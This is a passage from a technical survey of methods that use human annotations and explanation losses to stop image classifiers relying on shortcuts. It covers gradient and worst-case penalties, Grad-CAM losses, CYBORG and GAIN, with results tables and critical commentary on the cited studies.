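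During training, one random draw per image is enough, since the errors average out over many steps. This adds one gradient computation per step, and the other images in the batch can serve as baselines. Erion and colleagues used synthetic data to compare attribution methods on 18 measures of whether a method finds the features a model depends on. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, usually by a little, and both did much better than plain gradients on most.

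Erion and colleagues use the term attribution prior for any differentiable penalty on attributions, including penalties that need no masks. Their prior for images is that neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions φ:

Ω = Σ |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|

They first divide each map by its standard deviation. Otherwise a network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its attributions without changing its predictions.

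Erion and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with this prior on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When they added strong random noise to the test images, the network was more than twice as accurate as one trained without the prior. Applying the same prior to gradients did not give this robustness. But accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. They had chosen the penalty strength by allowing accuracy to drop by up to 10%, and with a limit of 1% the gain in robustness was modest.

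A smoothness prior needs no annotation, but it doesn't distinguish legitimate features from spurious ones. A network could rely on a coloured patch and still have a smooth attribution map, because the patch is a compact region. Erion and colleagues also tested priors that use more specific knowledge. To predict how leukaemia patients respond to drugs, they required related genes to have similar attributions. This reduced prediction error with expected gradients but made no significant difference with plain gradients.

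Erion and colleagues also dispute the claim that CDEP needs less time and memory than expected gradients. Rieger and colleagues had left expected gradients out of the skin-lesion comparison because they found it too slow and memory-intensive. Erion and colleagues attribute the measured difference to errors in Rieger and colleagues' implementation of expected gradients, and report that the method often trains faster than CDEP.

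### Training on the worst change to the marked pixels

Heo and colleagues drop the saliency map altogether. If the marked pixels are irrelevant, changing them should not affect the answer, so they train the network to give the right label under the most damaging change:

total loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y), with every |εᵢ| ≤ κ

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss. The mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only irrelevant pixels change. κ limits the change to each pixel, and α sets the weight of the new term.

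If the range is too narrow, the worst case can look harmless. In the opening example, an image with shade 0 and κ = 0.3 can reach only h(0.3) = 0.018. With κ = 1, the range covers the whole step.

They analyse a regression with one relevant and one irrelevant input. They fit a Gaussian process, which infers a function from the data and an assumption about how quickly the function varies, and require a zero gradient along the irrelevant input at every training point. They show that moving the irrelevant input still changes the output, and that the lower bound on this change grows with how quickly the function can vary. The developer can reduce the change only by assuming a very smooth function, which also makes it harder to fit the relevant input. They derive an upper bound on the change for training on worst-case changes. This bound shrinks as the training covers more values of the irrelevant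 input, without extra smoothing.

The results for a small neural network matched this argument. With a gradient penalty and no weight penalty, its decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant input at each training point but curved between those points. A strong weight penalty straightened the boundary. Training on worst-case changes produced a nearly straight boundary without a weight penalty.

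No algorithm can find the exact maximum efficiently for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues test three approximations:

- Random noise on the marked pixels, averaged over several samples.
- A search that repeatedly moves the marked pixels in the direction that raises the loss. It can miss the worst case.
- Interval bounds, which pass the full range of each marked pixel through the network and calculate a limit that the loss cannot exceed. The limit becomes too loose in large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

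All three have trouble when many pixels are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues show why with a linear model trained with added random noise. Suppose D irrelevant inputs each equal the label exactly, and one relevant input equals the label plus an error of variance 1/K. If the added noise has variance 1, the relevant input gets the weight K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant input but only 0.02 for 400, because the noise averages out across the many copies of the label. Heo and colleagues therefore also combine worst-case training with the gradient penalty.

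The table shows worst-group accuracy in Heo and colleagues' experiments. In their version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half of each picture and changes sides at random, which makes the task much harder than the original. The plant images show healthy or diseased leaves, and ordinary networks use the background to classify them. No images from outside the laboratory were available, so Heo and colleagues tested on leaves with the background replaced by a uniform colour.

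| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst case by search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst case by intervals | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

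The improvement on the decoy digits comes from combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds, which have different weaknesses. The gradient penalty alone reduced the network's median gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but it also shrank the gradients on the digit, so the decoy's gradients were still 26% as large as the digit's. With interval bounds alone, the decoy's gradients were only 5% as large as the digit's, but their median was 6.7. Combining the methods reduced both the median and the ratio.

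The search combined with the gradient penalty reached 69.6% on benign skin lesions without patches and 70.4% on malignant ones. These results are more balanced than those of either CDEP or the gradient penalty alone, although the malignant figure is still nine points below the unguided network's.

### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues return to gradients, but they penalise the largest one that any change to the marked pixels can produce:

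total loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ξ of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, with ‖ξ‖ < ε

In the opening example, this detects the step from further away than the worst-case loss does. Within 0.3 of x = 0, h rises by only 0.018, but its gradient rises from 0.0009 to 0.35.

The theoretical case for the method is that if the gradient on the marked pixels stays below δ throughout the neighbourhood, a change of size ε to those pixels can move the output by at most δε. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivative, which is false in general, but the δε bound doesn't need that assumption.

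They approximate the maximum by random sampling, a search or interval bounds. Their formulas for these versions measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the image, whereas the objective above uses the size of the gradient. This matters if the output is linear in the decoy, because the gradient is then the same everywhere and a penalty on its change alone would be zero.

Worst-group accuracy was as follows. The decoy skin images are a new dataset of medical photographs with a coloured square in one corner.

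| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy skin images | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Worst-case loss by intervals, and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Largest gradient by sampling | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Largest gradient by search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
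| Largest gradient by intervals | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The interval version beat the earlier methods on all four datasets, but on the skin lesions it led the best of them by less than one point, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points between runs. The sampling version did best on the skin lesions but poorly on the plants, where its results varied by 29 points. The interval version's accuracy also dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers.

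On Decoy MNIST, they also removed masks. The interval version kept its accuracy with most of the masks gone and failed only when none were left. Errors in the masks did more harm than removing most of them. Masks that were too large hurt most because they also suppressed relevant pixels, while masks that were too small made little difference.

Another experiment by Ghitu and colleagues casts doubt on earlier results. They kept the usual penalty on the network's weights fixed and reduced the number of masks. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the methods that use a weight penalty, including the original gradient penalty, hardly changed, but it fell quickly when they changed the weight penalty. They suggest that in much previous work, the weight penalty either did most to remove the shortcut or was essential to the result. Researchers who tune the weight penalty for one method but not for another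 could therefore attribute an effect to the masks that they did not have.

### Constraining which image regions support the answer

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into 50 regions and adds them to a set one at a time, each time choosing the region that most increases F, a score for how well the set supports the network's prediction. The search stops after ten regions, or earlier if the set alone gives the network a confidence above 0.8. The search uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so a flat gradient doesn't affect it. However, it relies on images with most of their content missing, which are unlike anything in the training data.

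The human guidance is a box or mask around the object that should determine the answer. If the top-ranked region overlaps too little with it, the deviation loss adds that region's score F to the training loss. Otherwise, the deviation loss is zero. A redundancy loss also penalises later regions outside the object if they add more to F than a set allowance. To save time, Chen and colleagues apply both losses only every tenth training step, and only to images that the network already classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75.

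Chen and colleagues tested the method on Saliency-Bench, a set of everyday photographs with object masks. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.5% for CLIP (a network pre-trained on images with captions), from 51.5% to 56.9% for a vision transformer, and from 55.0% to 55.9% for ResNet-101 (a convolutional network). The original gradient penalty changed accuracy on the same networks by −0.5, +2.2 and 0 points. With the new method, the top-ranked region also fell on the object more often, for example in 54.6% of images instead of 43.6% for the vision transformer. That measure favours the new method, because they computed it with the same attribution technique they had used in training. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training ones, so the gains in accuracy don't show whether the networks stopped relying on a shortcut.

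Chen and colleagues also applied the method to AgentCPM-GUI, a multimodal language model that reads a screenshot and an instruction, writes out its reasoning and chooses where to click. They collected 936 one-step tasks on Android phones and drew a box around the correct button or icon in each. They used a different attribution technique, designed for language models, to identify which parts of the screen supported the reasoning and the click together. Training then penalised support from outside the box.

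The share of clicks that landed in the right box rose from 84.61% with ordinary fine-tuning to 89.23%. When the most important region was on the target, the share rose from 96.22% to 100%. These percentages all fit a test set of 65 tasks, or a multiple of 65. If there were 65, three more clicks landed in the right box, which could easily be chance.

### Detection, cost and annotation

The methods differ in the kinds of reliance they can penalise and in the work they require. The training times below are multiples of ordinary training time. The first three come from Rieger and colleagues' small network on Decoy MNIST, and the last from Chen and colleagues' larger networks.

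| Method | What it penalises | Computing cost | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Slope at the training image | 2.4 times | Masks of irrelevant pixels |
| CDEP | A pixel group's own contribution | 3.6 times, less with frozen layers | Masks, or a rule about single pixels |
| Expected gradients | Average slope on paths from other images | 3.8 times, though its inventors dispute this | Masks, or a general property such as smoothness |
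| Worst-case loss | Errors caused by changing marked pixels | High for search; low for intervals, in small networks only | Masks of irrelevant pixels |
| Largest nearby gradient | Steepest slope within a set range | Repeated gradients for sampling and search; up to 4 times for interval bounds | Masks of irrelevant pixels |
| Region subsets | Support from regions outside the object | 1.8 to 10.9 times | Boxes or masks of the relevant object |

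The worst-case methods have the best evidence for shortcuts in a known place, such as a patch or a background, because their gains appear on test groups where the shortcut is absent or misleading. For shortcuts inside the object, the region method penalises nothing within the box, and masks of irrelevant pixels can't mark the object's colour without also marking its shape. CDEP's rule about single pixels is the only approach here that has reduced reliance on such a shortcut, and it did so on toy images.

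None of these papers tests all six methods, and scores from different papers are not comparable. For interval bounds combined with the gradient penalty, Heo and colleagues report 80.1% on the plant images, while Ghitu and colleagues report 76.0%. On the skin lesions, Heo and colleagues report the lower score, 65.2% compared with 70.9%. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between methods within a single paper.

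## Comparing class activation maps with human annotations

The explanation losses covered so far mostly restrict how a network may use pixels marked as irrelevant. Others compare a whole class activation map, often from Grad-CAM, with a mask or box around the evidence a person would use. These maps are coarse. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, so a roughly drawn box may be as precise as the map. The developer's choice of how to measure the distance between the map and the annotation affects what the network learns.

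### Three distances on a map of four cells

Let Aᵢ be the saliency of cell i, with negative values replaced by zero, and let Mᵢ be 1 for cells inside the box and 0 for the others. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, use the squared distance:

squared distance = Σᵢ (Mᵢ − Aᵢ)²

Several earlier methods use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

L1 distance = Σᵢ |Mᵢ − Aᵢ|

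Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, propose the energy loss. It is the share of saliency inside the mask, with a minus sign so that training raises the share:

energy loss = −Σᵢ MᵢAᵢ / Σᵢ Aᵢ

Suppose that an image has four cells and the box covers cells 1 and 2.

| Map | Share inside the box | L1 distance | Squared distance |
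|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The second map has no saliency outside the box, so the energy loss cannot improve it. Its L1 distance is still 1.0 because cell 2 is empty. The third map has a fifth of its saliency outside the box, yet both distances rate it better than the second. They reward a network for filling the box, even at the price of some saliency elsewhere. (Rao and colleagues divide each map by its largest value and average over the cells, which changes the L1 figures but not their order.)

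The L1 distance trains the network to spread saliency over the whole annotation mask, which makes sense if the mask outlines the object exactly and the whole object matters. But a rectangle around a bird also contains background, and the L1 distance trains the network to put saliency there too. The energy loss lets the network use only the beak, but it also lets the network ignore other useful parts of the object.

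The squared distance does less than the L1 distance to remove faint saliency spread over the whole image. A hundred background cells with a saliency of 0.1 add 10 to the L1 distance but only 1 to the squared distance. The energy loss counts only positive saliency, so it does not penalize background evidence against a class.

### Four losses on everyday photographs

Rao and colleagues compared the energy and L1 losses with two others. One is a cross-entropy loss that rewards high saliency inside the box and ignores everything outside it. The other extends the gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* to any saliency method. It penalizes the squared saliency outside the box and ignores the inside.

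They fine-tuned three kinds of ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, whose photographs often contain several labelled objects. For the ordinary network, the saliency map was the input gradient multiplied by the input. The second, an X-DNN, is modified to allow exact integrated gradients in a single backward pass. The third was a B-cos network, which has explanations built into its architecture. They applied each loss to maps at the input, final and intermediate layers. For every combination, they tried three values of λ and kept the checkpoints that were Pareto-optimal for F1, share of saliency inside the box and intersection over union. To limit computation, they guided the map of only one randomly chosen object class per image at each training step.

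The energy loss gave the best combinations of F1 and saliency inside the box, and the L1 loss gave the best intersection over union. Each loss did best on the measure it most resembles, so these results alone don't favour either. Rao and colleagues made a more independent comparison using the pixel-level outlines that exist for some VOC test images. They measured how much of the saliency within a box fell on the object itself, and the energy loss beat the L1 loss for every network and layer they tested. Both losses used only boxes in training. The cross-entropy loss changed the maps very little.

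The type of network mattered as much as the loss. At the input layer, the best B-cos network put 71.7% of its saliency inside the boxes, with an F1 of 79.4%. The X-DNN reached 62.3% with an F1 of 68.9%, and the ordinary network 55.8% with an F1 of 69.0%. At the final layer, where maps are coarse and less noisy, guidance worked for all three. Training on input-level maps is slow, but Rao and colleagues found that guiding a B-cos network at a middle layer improved its input-level maps almost as much and made training 1.7 times as fast.

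A few networks improved on both measures, including one X-DNN that gained 7.2 percentage points of saliency inside the boxes and 1.4 points of F1. In general, though, better maps came with a lower F1. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs have the same context as the training ones. If people usually stand next to bicycles in both, a network that ignores the person loses useful evidence.

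In *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024) found no such drop in classification performance. They trained on full-resolution maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. As their explanation loss, they applied the ordinary loss for segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) to the maps of all classes at once. They suggest that the explanation and classification losses support each other. A map's pixel scores add up to roughly the class score, so lowering the whole map of an absent class also lowers that class's score, as the classification loss requires. For a class that is present, the explanation loss raises the map on the object and lowers it elsewhere, so the two losses can still conflict. With few pixel-level labels,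 their networks segmented VOC 2012 photographs up to 10 percentage points better than comparable networks built for segmentation.

### Oversized boxes and few annotations

To imitate careless annotation, Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% and scored the resulting maps against the original boxes. Scores hardly changed with the energy loss but became steadily worse with the L1 loss. This follows from the formulas, because the L1 loss trains the map to fill the whole box, including the added background, whereas the energy loss only stops penalizing attribution in the strip between the two boxes.

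This agrees with Ghitu and colleagues' finding that masks of irrelevant pixels did little harm when they were too small. An oversized box around the object is the same kind of error, because it also leaves some irrelevant pixels unpenalised. Neither result covers boxes that cut off part of the object or sit in the wrong place. With such boxes, the energy loss would penalise legitimate evidence.

The method also needs few boxes. With boxes for 1% of the VOC training set, which is 25 images, the energy loss raised the share of saliency inside the boxes by as much as 23.0 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Intersection over union rose by at most 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. With boxes for 10% of the images, the results were close to those with every image annotated. Rao and colleagues raised λ when boxes were scarce so that the few annotated images still noticeably affected training.

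### Waterbirds with a perfect shortcut

A better map matters most if the network also stops using the shortcut. Rao and colleagues tested whether it does on Waterbirds-100, where every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. The worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues cannot help here, because the rare groups have no training images. Rao and colleagues also removed these groups from the validation set, so images without the shortcut did not influence their choice of checkpoint. They used bounding boxes for 1% of the training images.

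The table shows accuracy on the two groups that were not in the training data. The first figure is for waterbirds on land and the second for landbirds on water.

| Training | Ordinary network | X-DNN | B-cos network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 53.7%, 39.6% | 38.6%, 39.8% | 43.4%, 37.2% |
| Energy, input layer | 47.9%, 42.4% | 49.2%, 47.0% | 56.1%, 40.4% |
| Energy, final layer | 60.7%, 56.1% | 54.2%, 42.5% | 53.1%, 41.0% |
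| L1, input layer | 51.1%, 46.1% | 41.8%, 40.4% | 51.1%, 37.0% |
| L1, final layer | 55.4%, 57.1% | 42.8%, 45.1% | 49.4%, 34.3% |

Rao and colleagues report waterbirds on land as the worst group. For the B-cos network, however, accuracy was lower on landbirds on water, where the energy loss at the input layer added only 3.2 points, compared with 12.7 on waterbirds on land. The ordinary network guided at its final layer has the best results. But the background matches the wrong bird in both groups, so an accuracy of 56.1% means that the network still chose the bird that matched the background 43.9% of the time.

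A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the boxes changed the networks' behaviour. Rao and colleagues made the background the correct answer and used the region outside the box as the mask. Bird and background always agree in the training images, so the labels divide the images the same way in both experiments and only the masks differ. Without guidance, the B-cos network answered "water" for 43.4% of waterbirds on land. With masks on 1% of the training images, the energy loss at the input layer raised this to 56.1% when the masks marked the bird and lowered it to 37.2% when they marked the background, a difference of 19 percentage points.

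### Synthetic faces and human judgment

A box around an object shows where the object is, but not which details people use. Boyd and colleagues wanted guidance about such details for telling photographs of real faces from synthetic ones, a task with no obvious object to outline.

The researchers showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and asked them to pick one and highlight the regions behind their decision. They kept only the markings from correct answers, averaged them for each face, blurred the result slightly and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. This gave 1,821 annotated faces, about half of them real. The participants were right 69.2% of the time, so the annotations came from people who were far from expert.

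The loss for each image is

(1 − α) · ‖human map − class activation map‖² − α · log p

where p is the probability of the correct class and α is 0.5. Boyd and colleagues used the original class activation map instead of Grad-CAM because it needs only a forward pass, which avoids differentiating a gradient.

They trained four kinds of network ten times each and tested them on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 synthetic ones from six generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator. The table shows the change in AUC from ordinary training to CYBORG for four of the generators. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

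| Network | ProGAN | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | StarGANv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.580 → 0.702 | 0.529 → 0.704 | 0.489 → 0.614 | 0.403 → 0.513 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.554 → 0.668 | 0.556 → 0.664 | 0.520 → 0.594 | 0.520 → 0.511 |
| Inception v3 | 0.595 → 0.785 | 0.630 → 0.801 | 0.557 → 0.701 | 0.468 → 0.468 |
| Xception | 0.740 → 0.725 | 0.826 → 0.873 | 0.701 → 0.771 | 0.431 → 0.473 |

The gains are large for most combinations, and they appear on new generators, where features peculiar to the training images are less likely to help. Boyd and colleagues describe all six generators as unseen, but StyleGAN2 also made half of the synthetic faces in the annotation study, so the gains on ProGAN and StyleGAN3 are more informative. No network could reliably recognise faces from StarGANv2, with or without guidance.

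Boyd and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way on seven times as many images. When results from all six generators were pooled, CYBORG did better for every type of network. More data gave better results in some individual cases, such as DenseNet-121 on StyleGAN2, where the AUC was 0.716 with more data and 0.704 with CYBORG. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

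They then replaced the human maps with automatic masks of the facial regions, which also improved on ordinary training, but by less. Part of CYBORG's benefit thus comes from directing the network to the face, which requires no annotators, and the rest from the details that people marked. Adding the loss to an existing detector of synthetic images raised its AUC only slightly, from 0.554 to 0.591.

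### Imprecise outlines and missing regions

*RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) discusses three predictable faults in human masks. People draw boundaries inexactly. They stop marking once they have shown enough to justify the label, so they may outline two wildflowers and leave out a third. Their masks are also binary, while saliency maps are continuous.

RES uses two masks, F for pixels that should matter and C for pixels that should not. Their difference H = F − C is 1 for relevant pixels, −1 for irrelevant ones and 0 for pixels that nobody marked. The explanation loss has two terms, and both skip the unmarked pixels:

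max(0, ‖Â − H‖ − α) + d(A, h(F, C))

In the first term, Â is the saliency map A with each pixel set to 1 if its value is above a threshold a and −1 if it is below. An algorithm picks the threshold that makes Â agree with as many of the marked pixels as possible. Disagreement smaller than the constant α is not penalized. During training, a smooth function replaces the sharp threshold because gradient descent can't work with a step function.

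The second term compares the continuous map with masks blurred by the function h, so that pixels just beyond a drawn boundary get intermediate targets. The version called RES-G uses a fixed Gaussian blur, while RES-L uses a few convolutional layers that learn the blur during training.

Take the map (0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and suppose an annotator marked cells 1 and 2 as relevant and cell 4 as irrelevant but overlooked cell 3. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 puts all three marked cells on the correct side, so the first term is zero. The L1 distance to the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) would be 1.6, of which 0.6 would penalize the network for using the overlooked cell. But the network can also use a shortcut in an unmarked region, as with the gradient penalty.

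Gao and colleagues tested RES on two tasks, each with only 100 training images: distinguishing men from women in COCO photographs, and natural scenes from urban ones. They compared it with GRADIA, which uses the L1 distance, and HAICS, which uses cross-entropy. All the methods guided the Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy and then intersection over union, averaged over five runs.

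| Training | Men and women | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 68.4%, 0.137 | 93.4%, 0.386 |
| GRADIA | 70.0%, 0.167 | 95.0%, 0.396 |
| HAICS | 69.3%, 0.176 | 94.9%, 0.413 |
| RES-G | 71.3%, 0.230 | 95.9%, 0.460 |
| RES-L | 70.4%, 0.236 | 95.5%, 0.446 |

RES improved the maps much more than it improved accuracy. Its advantage was clearest with only 10 or 20 training images, where GRADIA and HAICS did worse than no guidance but RES still helped. Gao and colleagues suggest that these simpler losses overfit to errors in the masks. It is less clear which part of RES explains the improvement. Performance changed little as the tolerance α varied from 0 to 0.3, so the blurring and the treatment of unmarked pixels probably matter more.

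Automatic masks don't have to be drawn by hand, but they introduce different errors. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues used masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects without knowing the classification task. It sometimes outlined the surroundings instead of the dog that determined the label. They trained classifiers on four sets of everyday photographs and four of wildlife. Hong and colleagues write that guidance from SAM improves performance, but on six of the eight sets their reported accuracy is lower with it than without an explanation loss. Using each pixel's brightness as the target, which gives the network no information about the object, produced higher accuracy than the SAM masks on six sets. A small gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything from the content of its masks.

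Their own method, ALIGN, trains a second network to produce the masks by finding a region that makes the classifier confident when the rest of the image is hidden, and unsure when the region itself is hidden. With these masks, accuracy on six of the eight sets was higher than without an explanation loss. However, the process uses no human guidance, so if the classifier relied on a coloured patch, the patch would meet both conditions and the mask would include it.

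### Chest X-rays with several findings

Boxes on medical images are often much larger than the disease they mark. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) studied the use of such boxes to guide training on VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. They trained a separate DenseNet-121 for each of seven diseases. Their explanation loss keeps the strongest half of the Grad-CAM map and penalises the share of that half outside the boxes, so it does not penalise a map for covering only part of a box.

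Faruqui and Dubey compared seven scores for Grad-CAM to differentiate. Three were the network's score for "disease" minus its score for "no disease", the absolute value of that difference, and its square. Another three were the same versions of the difference in probability, and the last was the disease score alone. With four weights for the explanation loss and a baseline, this made 224 networks.

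Test accuracy was similar for all seven scores. Median accuracy stayed stable as the weight of the explanation loss increased, although the mean fell slightly and the results became more variable. The maps differed more between scores. Faruqui and Dubey conclude that u² gives the most consistent localisation and that the disease score alone gives the worst. They attribute the advantage of u² partly to probabilities levelling off near 0 and 1, which leaves small gradients.

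The mathematics casts doubt on part of this ranking. The difference in probability is itself a function of u, so six of the seven scores have the form g(u). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a feature map A is

∂g(u)/∂A = g′(u) · ∂u/∂A

The factor g′(u) is a single number for the whole image, so if it is positive, rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 cancels it. All six scores therefore give the same map, apart from rounding errors, for a diseased image that the network classifies correctly. The maps differ when the network misclassifies a diseased image, because the squared and absolute scores then have a negative g′(u) and their maps show the evidence for "no disease". Faruqui and Dubey trained one network per setting, so some of the differences between the scores may be due to chance.

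Giving the explanation loss more weight made the maps more selective. More of the total saliency fell inside the boxes, but fewer boxes contained any strong saliency. The share of the strongest saliency inside the boxes also fell, which is odd because the loss is one minus that share. As written, the formula counts the cells above a cut-off, which gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the training must have used a smoother version. That difference may explain why the share fell.

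An X-ray can show several abnormalities at once, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around a lung. If the loss merges all the boxes into one mask, a network can base its diagnosis of fluid on the heart without a penalty. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) instead computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality in the image and compares it only with the boxes for that abnormality. Rao and colleagues had already matched each map to the boxes of its own class, but they did this for only one random class per image.

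For each abnormality, the loss keeps only saliency of at least half the maximum and penalises the share that falls outside the boxes. It averages these penalties within each abnormality first, then across abnormalities, so a rare abnormality has as much influence as a common one. If nine images of a common abnormality each have a penalty of 0.2 and one image of a rare abnormality has a penalty of 1, this procedure gives 0.6, while a plain average gives 0.28.

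Faruqui and Dubey trained four networks to recognise 14 abnormalities. The table compares training without guidance to training with the largest guidance weight they tried. Micro-F1 is the F1 score over all individual yes-or-no decisions. Mean average precision measures how well the network ranks images for each abnormality.

| Network | Saliency inside the boxes | Micro-F1 | Mean average precision |
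|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% → 62.5% | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% → 55.1% | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% → 40.3% | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% → 57.0% | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The smallest weight, 0.1, produced most of the improvement in the maps, raising EfficientNet-B1 to 55.3%. Classification changed much less. For ViT-B/32, the heaviest weight increased false alarms, and the share of positive findings that were correct fell from 67.5% to 56.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences in classification may be due to chance.

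Guidance helped least when a box was much smaller than one cell of the map, as in some cases of lung scarring. In some Swin-B maps for an enlarged heart, saliency moved onto the black border that pads the image to a square. Faruqui and Dubey measured the maps with the same Grad-CAM method used in training. They state that the improvement doesn't establish that the boxed regions cause the predictions. Their test images also come from the same collection as the training images, so testing on them wouldn't expose a shortcut.

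## Networks with an attention map or an exact explanation built in

A classifier trained with a loss on its Grad-CAM maps does not use those maps to make predictions. Some researchers have instead made the map part of the computation. Depending on the design, the map determines which parts of an image the network receives, rescales the features used for the prediction, or consists of the terms that add up to the class score. Papers on the first two kinds of design usually call it an attention map.

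### GAIN: erasing what the map covers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, introduced the Guided Attention Inference Network, or GAIN. A classifier needs only the most telling part of an object to get the label right, so its map often leaves out the rest. GAIN trains the network to produce a more complete map by running each training image I through it twice:

1. The network classifies the image, and the software computes a Grad-CAM map A_c for each class c in the label. The map stays inside the calculation that training differentiates, so a loss that depends on the map can change the network's weights.
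2. A steep S-shaped function turns the map into a soft mask, T(A_c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A_c − σ))). The mask is close to 1 where the saliency exceeds the threshold σ and close to 0 elsewhere.
3. The mask erases the highlighted region, giving a new image I*_c = I − T(A_c) ⊙ I.
4. The same network scores the new image. The attention mining loss is the average score that remains for the n classes in the label:

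L_am = (1/n) Σ_c s_c(I*_c)

Training minimises L_cl + αL_am, where L_cl is the classification loss and α is 1.

Suppose a boat contributes 2 to the score for "boat", the water around it contributes 3, and the map covers only the boat. Erasing the boat leaves a score of 3. Training can reduce this score by extending the map over the water or by making the network respond less to water, and the mining loss doesn't favour either. The loss uses no human guidance, and a map that covers both the object and a shortcut satisfies it.

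The extended version adds guidance in the form of annotation masks H_c, for as many images as have them:

L_ext = L_cl + αL_am + ωL_e, with L_e = (1/n) Σ_c (A_c − H_c)²

Li and colleagues set ω to 10. In the example, L_e penalises a map that extends over the water, so the network can then reduce the mining loss, L_am, only by responding less to water. A network might satisfy L_e by changing its map alone, but L_am depends on how the network scores an altered image. This check could fail, because erasing leaves a dark hole, and a network could learn to give a low score to any image with one.

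### Segmentation, and boats out of water

Li and colleagues tested GAIN mainly on segmentation. They trained it on 10,582 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, kept the pixels with at least 20% of each map's maximum saliency, and used these regions as starting points for SEC, an existing segmentation method. The mean intersection over union was 55.3% on the validation set and 56.8% on the test set, compared with 50.7% and 51.7% for SEC with its original starting points. With 1,464 annotation masks, the scores rose to 60.5% and 62.1%.

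These scores measure how completely the maps cover objects, which has little to do with how the classifier reasons. For example, a network whose map covers the whole boat may still be using the water to classify the image.

Li and colleagues addressed that question in a smaller experiment. They collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats, and checked whether each network detected a boat in each picture. The networks came from the segmentation experiments, so the guided ones had also been trained with masks for other objects.

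| Test images | Ordinary training | GAIN, no masks | GAIN, 9 boat masks | GAIN, 78 boat masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC validation set | 83% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Boats without water | 42% | 48% | 64% | 84% |
| Water without boats | 30% | 62% | 68% | 84% |
| Both new sets | 36% | 55% | 66% | 84% |

The ordinary network wrongly detected a boat in 70% of the pictures that showed only water. GAIN without masks corrected many of these errors but hardly improved on pictures of boats out of water. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely on both the boat and the water, so water alone was no longer enough for it to detect a boat. Masks helped with both kinds of picture. Increasing the number of boat masks from 9 to 78 added one point on the validation set but 18 on the new pictures, so testing on the validation set alone would have missed most of the benefit.

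Each set has 50 pictures, so one picture changes the score by two percentage points, but a rise from 36% to 84% is far too large to be chance. It is less clear which part of the method produced the rise, because Li and colleagues report no results for a network trained with masks but without the mining loss.

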